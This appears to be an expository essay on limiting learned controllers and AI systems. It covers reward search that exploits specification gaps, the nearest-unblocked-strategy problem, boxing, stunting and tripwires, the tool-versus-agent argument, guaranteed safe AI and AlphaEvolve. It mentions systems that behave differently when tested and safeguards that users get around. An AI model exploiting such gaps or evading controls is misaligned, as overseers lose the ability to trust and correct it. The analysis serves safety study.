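A search can improve greatly while the grammar stays the same, as it did when Liu and colleagues started their search for Karel programs from GPT-4's drafts.

A better search is more likely to find rare faults. Suppose one program in a million exploits a gap in the specification. A search that tries 10,000 programs at random has a 1% chance of finding such a program, while one that tries 10 million is almost certain to find one. If the exploit also raises the reward, a search guided by reward will find it sooner than a random one.

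A proof that covers the whole class rules out such programs, but only if its assumptions are true. The braking car's test assumes that the brakes deliver 8 m/s². Suppose they are worn and deliver only 7, so the car needs 28.6 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A mediocre learner that always brakes 30 metres from the wall stops with more than a metre to spare. A better learner, trained to save time, learns that the test lets it accelerate as close as 27.51 metres from the wall, does so, and hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The proof covers both controllers and its assumption is false for both, but only the better learner drives close enough to the limit for the error to matter.

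Learners use up their safety margins in practice. In the drone-delivery test by Heck and colleagues, the agent trained only for reward took all of the 20% risk that its shield allowed. A safe record with a weak learner is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will be safe. When the learner improves, the designer should retest the assumptions behind the limit at the edge of what it permits.

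### Forbidden acts and their neighbours

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the control of advanced AI, described the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. In the standard example, programmers ask an AI to make people happy and find that it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts looking for a new one that has not been prohibited. Each ban removes the AI's best remaining option, so it turns to the next best, which is often very similar.

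The argument applies to a system that searches for whatever scores highest among too many options for anyone to list every near equivalent of a banned act. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, where a person can check all nine squares and confirm that none of the others is equivalent to the centre. It also assumes that the designer cannot state exactly what is valuable, since otherwise one instruction would exclude every bad option.

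The delivery cart shows how the problem affects different kinds of limit. Suppose its owner adds a "turn" command, and there is an open lift shaft beside square 1. Turning there sends the cart down the shaft and ends the trip after one step, for a return of −1, which is higher than the −2 for driving to the bay.

- If the designer has only forbidden "left" in square 1, the best controller now drives into the shaft.
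- If the designer has listed the permitted moves, "turn" is unavailable until someone adds it to the list.
- If the designer relies on a shield, someone has to recompute it, because the old model does not describe "turn". If the specification still forbids only square 0, the new shield will allow the fall.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore counts against lists of forbidden acts but supports lists of permitted ones, and he recommends keeping an AI within approved categories of strategy. A computed shield is less vulnerable than a hand-written list of bans because it blocks every route to an unsafe state in its model. However, it may still allow a strategy that causes a harm the specification leaves out.

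### Systems that only answer questions

A short list of permitted actions can still allow a great deal. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even if each answer is limited to 20 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible answers. ACAS X also only gives advice, but it has 16 advisories, few enough for researchers to analyse the consequences of each.

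Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses several ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the main ones. Boxing minimises contact with the outside world, although a useful system needs some contact. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. Stunting limits the system's abilities or information, but it is hard to make a system safe this way without making it useless, and a strong system may infer a lot from a little information. Tripwires shut the system down if a test finds that it has crossed some boundary. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains that Bostrom wants such controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent because it may be impossible to impose them afterwards.

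The reading guide objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly just gain time, because if one developer restricts its system, another may release an unrestricted one that overtakes it. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted system could be almost as useful as an unrestricted one, or could help people reach a more stable situation. The objection concerns competition between developers and does not show that the limits themselves fail. It applies to any limit that puts a developer at a disadvantage, including one backed by a proof.

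Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions the picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues a goal, and describes instead a collection of AI services that each deliver a bounded result using bounded resources and time. Each service has a list of permitted tasks and a budget, so the objection to lists of forbidden acts does not apply directly. But a budget for each service does not limit what the services do together, just as the drug pump's individually safe doses added up to a dangerous total. The services can also include AI research and development, so a collection of them could produce systems that no longer fit the original bounds.

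### Why users ask for more

Gwern Branwen's widely cited 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that limits of this kind will not last. It compares "tool AIs", which only give people information to act on, with "agent AIs", which act for themselves, and argues that agents will be both more economically competitive and more intelligent.

The economic argument is about speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the rate of decisions. The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human judgement contributed a lot at first, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

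The argument about intelligence is that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose which data to collect and how much computation to spend on a problem. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to do nothing but give information. In the notation of hypothesis spaces,

$$\Pi \subseteq \Pi' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi'} J(\pi)$$

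where J is the return. Enlarging the space from Π to Π′ can never lower the best available score. (The learner still has to find the best controller, and Branwen notes that this needs enough data.)

The inequality explains the pressure to widen a limit, but J is whatever the designer measures. Removing the cart's mask raises its best return, starting from square 1, from −2 to −1. A company that compares systems by their scores would see this as an improvement, even though the cart now falls down the stairs.

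*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* addresses systems limited to a list of permitted acts, in this case giving advice. It grants that a linear model may be extremely safe and predictable, but calls it hopeless to expect everyone to use one instead of a neural network. Later events support the general forecast, since many companies now let agents edit files and send messages. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument that developers are building agents because users want them and because doing so makes business sense. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intended.

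The speed argument is much weaker against limits that software enforces. A computer can run a braking test in far less than a tenth of a second without human approval, so an autonomous car can use one. The remaining pressure to widen a limit depends on how much useful behaviour it excludes. Under ELBA's strict policies, agents complete at least a third fewer tasks, which gives users a strong reason to switch the policies off. The Youla parameterisation excludes only destabilising controllers, so a designer who wants stability loses nothing by keeping it.

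### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to base the safety of even very capable systems on proofs. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model (its term for an environment model), a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces evidence, which anyone can audit, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. This evidence may be a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation.

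Their definition also sets conditions on the inputs. The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible.

Much of their case rests on the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Their case also includes a comparison between AI and bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

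One of their examples overstates what testing can show. They suggest that a car that drives a million miles without human intervention probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without failing. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles, and only if driving conditions stay the same.

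The main objection to the proposal is older than the proposal. Smith and Barwise pointed out that a proof relates a program to a model, and that nobody can prove that the model fits the world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly allow for this by using several world models, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose a designer is 99% sure of a set of models in which the chance of harm is at most 0.01%, and knows nothing about what happens if they are all wrong. The overall bound on the chance of harm is then

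$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0101$$

or about 1%. Almost all of this comes from doubt about the models. Reducing the proved risk to zero would lower the total only to 1%, whereas halving the doubt would nearly halve it.

The specification is also hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rule that an AI should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a person, but they acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. The problem of the nearest unblocked strategy therefore returns, because the proof can block every route to a harm that the specification describes, but a strong search may find a high-scoring strategy that causes a harm the specification omits.

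More recent work has not removed these difficulties. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) supports combining learning with verification, but observes that existing methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale. Delgrange writes that in open-ended settings "such assumptions collapse". Gumbau Mezquita makes the broader claim that generality and lasting certification conflict, but the argument is less convincing.

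### Languages that add to themselves

Some learners enlarge their own language. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solves a set of problems in a small language, finds fragments that recur in the solutions, and adds them to the language as new routines, so later solutions can be shorter. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, uses GPT-4 to write routines in JavaScript and stores the successful ones for reuse. LILO, a 2024 successor to DreamCoder, also uses a language model to name and document the routines it learns.

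A new routine built entirely from existing commands can defeat a limit on program length, even though it adds no behaviour that a longer program could not already produce. Suppose the drug pump's designer allows programs of at most four instructions with no loops, and the only way to give the drug is a 5 mg dose. A program can then give at most 20 mg in total. If the learner defines a routine that gives four doses, a four-instruction program can give 80 mg. A budget that the software checks at every dose would still work, because it applies to the basic command rather than to program length. Any proof about the basic commands also still holds, provided that new routines can control the machine only through those commands.

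Learned routines also complicate statistical guarantees. Suppose a program is 20 commands long, in a language with five distinct commands, and never fails in 1,000 test environments. The bound for a finite hypothesis class limits its failure rate to 3.7%, at 99% confidence. If adding a sixth command to the language shortens the program to five commands, the same formula gives 1.4%. But the lower figure is valid only if the learner chose the new command without using the test environments. Otherwise, the designer has to count all the commands the learner might have added.

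People widen the language too. Google DeepMind's FunSearch could change only one Python function at a time. In its successor, AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite whole programs in many programming languages, and automatic evaluators score the results. *AlphaEvolve* reports that performance on a matrix-multiplication task dropped significantly when the system could change only one part of the program. This is direct evidence of the pressure Branwen describes.

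A wider space does little harm when software can check each answer exactly. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best method of this general kind had used 49. The evaluator rounds the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half numbers, so that it does not accept a method that is only approximately correct. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve mainly to write programs that search for mathematical objects, rather than the objects themselves. Nobody has to trust such a program if a separate check confirms what it finds, just as Sha's checker made it unnecessary to trust the fast sorting program.

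When no exact check exists, widening the language means the evaluator has to reject programs that a narrower language would have excluded. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person still supplies the task instructions, an initial program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Such users no longer have to write a grammar, but they still have to work out what it would have excluded.

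### When a language model writes the specification

Language models can also write the limits, as in RoboGuard. Wrong or missing rules there let unsafe plans through in 2.3% of trials under the strongest attack.

Even a low error rate adds up if the system keeps revising its rules. If each revision has an independent 2% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one in 35 revisions is about 51%.

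Delgrange proposes a system that would make such revisions as it works. When a robot enters unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would propose a specification and write a program that models the new environment. A verifier would check this model against the specification, and the language model would use any counterexamples to revise its work. The robot would then act, collect more data and begin again. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot has to deliver a package without hitting workers or other robots. A blocked corridor makes part of the specification impossible to satisfy, so the language model rewrites the specification. The proposal includes no experiments and therefore no error rates.

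The verifier in this scheme compares two documents that the same language model wrote. If the model omits forklifts from its description of a shortcut, the shortcut will pass. Delgrange recognises this danger and wants the verifier to mark rarely visited routes as uncertified until there is enough data. But Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model in training when verification succeeds, which could favour weak specifications and simplified worlds because they are easier to verify. A designer could reduce the risk by letting the model update the map and the route but requiring a person to approve any change to the collision rule.

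### The scheduling rule that Google chose

Commercial pressure does not always favour the less restricted controller. At Google's data centres, a system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while it still has idle processors, or the reverse, and the leftover capacity is then stranded. AlphaEvolve found this rule for scoring the machines that could take a job:

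$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here c is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score, alongside other objectives. In an invented example, a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Free capacity | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
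| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.88 |
| 16 cores, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

The second machine scores worst because the job would use half of its free cores but little of its memory. The two fractions in the formula penalise this imbalance. Of the balanced machines, the one with more room scores better.

AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator based on past workloads, and the developers tested the rule on recent data that the search had not used. After Google introduced it everywhere, it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's total computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) said that the rule had been in use for over a year. The developers chose it over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The 0.7% is capacity that would otherwise be stranded, so it does not measure the rule's advantage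 over a neural controller.

They call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction", because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. Borg's check acts as a mask, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine without enough memory. The same protection would apply if a neural network produced the scores, so this part of the guarantee does not depend on the rule being readable.

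Even a rule this short is easy to misread. In the code, c and m are named "residuals", which normally means what is left over, although they measure what the job would use. A reader relying on the names would expect the rule to favor a tight fit, but among balanced machines it favors the emptier one. The printed formula also divides by m, so it works only if every job requests some memory.

Google has since given AlphaEvolve more to do, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the project, describes it as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. It also proposed a circuit that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of AI chips. The design was counterintuitive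 even though AlphaEvolve writes circuits in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use. For an earlier, simpler circuit change, the developers had required verification that the chip would still compute the same results.
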